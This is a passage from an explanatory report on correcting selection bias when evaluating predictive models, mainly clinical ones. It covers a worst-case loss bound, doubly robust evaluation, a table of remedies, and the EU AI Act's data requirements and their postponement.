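Sometimes a developer knows only some of the variables that affected selection. Liu and colleagues offer an upper bound on how badly an existing model could perform in the target population. They divide the variables behind selection into two sets. The developer knows the full distribution of the first set, Ũ, in the target population. For the second set, U*, the developer has individual records in the dataset but only averages and measures of spread for the target population. The bound is

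loss in the target population ≤ average in the data of (w × φ × loss)

The first factor, w, is an ordinary weight based on Ũ. The second, φ, accounts for the worst-case effect of U*. For each record, φ is the highest frequency of identical records at any value of U*, divided by their overall frequency, with both frequencies measured among people with the same Ũ.

Suppose income and disability affected who entered a hospital's data. The developer knows how many people in the country are at each income level, but not how many of them are disabled. At one income level, the model makes mistakes about only one kind of patient. These patients make up 30% of the disabled people in the data, 5% of the others and 10% overall. The factor φ for their records is 0.3/0.1 = 3, so the bound on the error rate at this income level is 30%, which is what the error rate would be if everyone at that level were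 disabled.

The bound is valid only if selection depended only on Ũ and U*, and if every kind of person in the target population also appears in the data. Since the developer may not know what belongs in U*, Liu and colleagues look for weights that make the dataset's averages match the published ones, then check which variables those weights depend on. U* cannot include the outcome or the features the model uses for prediction.

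They tested the method on All of Us, an American biobank with more than 600,000 participants, by simulating selection among 255,612 of them. The bound was at or above the true loss, allowing for a small tolerance, in 97% of tests. The best ordinary weighting method achieved this in 82%, and raking in 79%. This comparison favours the bound, because the other methods estimate the loss itself and so will sometimes come out too low. On average, the ordinary methods were closer to the true loss, underestimating it by 0.01, while the bound exceeded it by 0.06. A developer who wants the most likely result may therefore prefer an ordinary estimate, and one who wants to avoid a higher loss than expected may prefer the bound.

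Liu and colleagues also used All of Us as the target population for a selected dataset, MIMIC-IV, which contains records of more than 200,000 patients from one American hospital. For models predicting high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the bound was close to the true loss and much more accurate than the alternatives. For a model predicting deaths in hospital, they could not check the bound because the target data lacked some of the necessary variables. All of Us is also a volunteer programme, so accuracy on its data does not guarantee accuracy for the whole country.

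A large design effect is one warning sign that the method's assumptions may be false, and a cautious user might set the limit at 10. In simulations, small samples and strong selection made the bound less reliable. The bound's main limitation for fairness is that it covers the population as a whole, so a model could stay within it and still perform very badly for a small group. Liu and colleagues leave bounds for separate groups to future research.

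### Two selection problems at once

A model built at one hospital may be used at another with different patients, and the first hospital may know the outcomes of only those patients whose doctors ordered a test. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston estimate a model's loss at the second hospital when both problems occur.

The method uses patients with known outcomes at the first hospital to predict the model's loss for each kind of patient, then averages these predictions over patients at the second hospital. It then adds a correction based on the difference between the actual and predicted losses at the first hospital. The correction gives more weight to patients who were unlikely to get the test and to kinds of patients who are more common at the second hospital. If the average predicted loss is 0.20 and the weighted losses are 0.03 higher than predicted, the final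 estimate is 0.23.

Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust. The correction averages zero if the predicted losses are right, even if the weights are wrong, and it removes the prediction errors if the weights are right. When both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, which is usually small.

The method still depends on four assumptions:

- At the first hospital, the decision to test depended only on recorded features.
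- Patients with the same features have the same chance of the outcome at both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient at the first hospital had some chance of a test.
- No kind of patient at the second hospital is absent or extremely rare at the first.

Ulichney and Coston tested the method on patient records from eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. They simulated outcomes and testing decisions so they would know the right answer. At the three hospitals whose patients differed most from the first hospital's, their estimate was the least biased. Methods that corrected only one of the two problems were often misleading, though at some hospitals one of them had a typical error similar to that of Ulichney and Coston's method.

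They then used real laboratory tests for four conditions. For a marker of heart strain, the uncorrected estimate of the model's error was much lower than their corrected estimate at two of the three hospitals. There are no results for patients whose doctors did not order the test, so this experiment shows that the choice of method matters but not which estimate was right. In further simulations, every method became more biased as an unrecorded variable had more influence on both testing and outcomes.

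Sensitivity analysis can show how much an unrecorded variable might matter. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) develops this approach for studies of a treatment's effect. The analyst assumes a strength for the unrecorded variable and calculates how far the result could move. Liu and colleagues object that analysts often choose this strength arbitrarily and can end up with a range too wide to be useful.

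### Matching the remedy to the cause

| What happened | Possible remedy | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Records went missing at random | More data, if the remaining sample is too small | More records from the same source |
| Selection depended on recorded features or group | Reweighting, including in the fairness measure | The distribution of those features in the target population |
| A rule gave some people no chance of selection | New data on those people, or a narrower target population | Access to the excluded people |
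| One group lost positive cases at random | Equal opportunity constraint, or extra weight for that group's positive cases | A faithful reference group, equal base rates and plenty of data |
| Several groups lost positive cases | Reweighting with a separate loss rate for each group | A small unbiased sample |
| An earlier decision, based on recorded features, determined whose outcomes are known | Doubly robust evaluation | The features of people without outcomes |
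| The developer has only summary figures for some causes of selection | Worst-case bound | Records of those variables in the dataset |
| Selection depended on something nobody recorded | Follow-up of missing people, or sensitivity analysis | New data, or a defensible limit on the hidden variable's influence |

A developer who chooses the wrong remedy can make the data worse. For example, if a group had lost members at random, giving extra weight to its positive cases would create a bias. Records of how people entered the dataset are therefore more useful for choosing a remedy than the size of the gap between groups.

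### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets rules for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the system will be used. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to correct them, and identify gaps in the data.

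These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 (law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products (trade association Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, 2026). The amendment also extends the legal basis for certain uses of personal data to detect bias (law firm Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). This may help providers who cannot compare groups because they don't know which people belong to which group.

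Article 10 sets no numerical test for "sufficiently representative". A provider's dataset could match every group's share of the population and still be missing half of one group's positive cases. The requirement for suitable statistical properties arguably covers this problem, but the text includes no retention ratio or similar measure.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon and colleagues complain that the law leaves providers to work out how to find and correct bias. They propose a "Data Bias Profile", a set of measurements that a provider can calculate without outside data. The profile would make datasets easier to compare, but a provider would still need outside information to tell a complete file of 1,000 loans from one that had lost 600.
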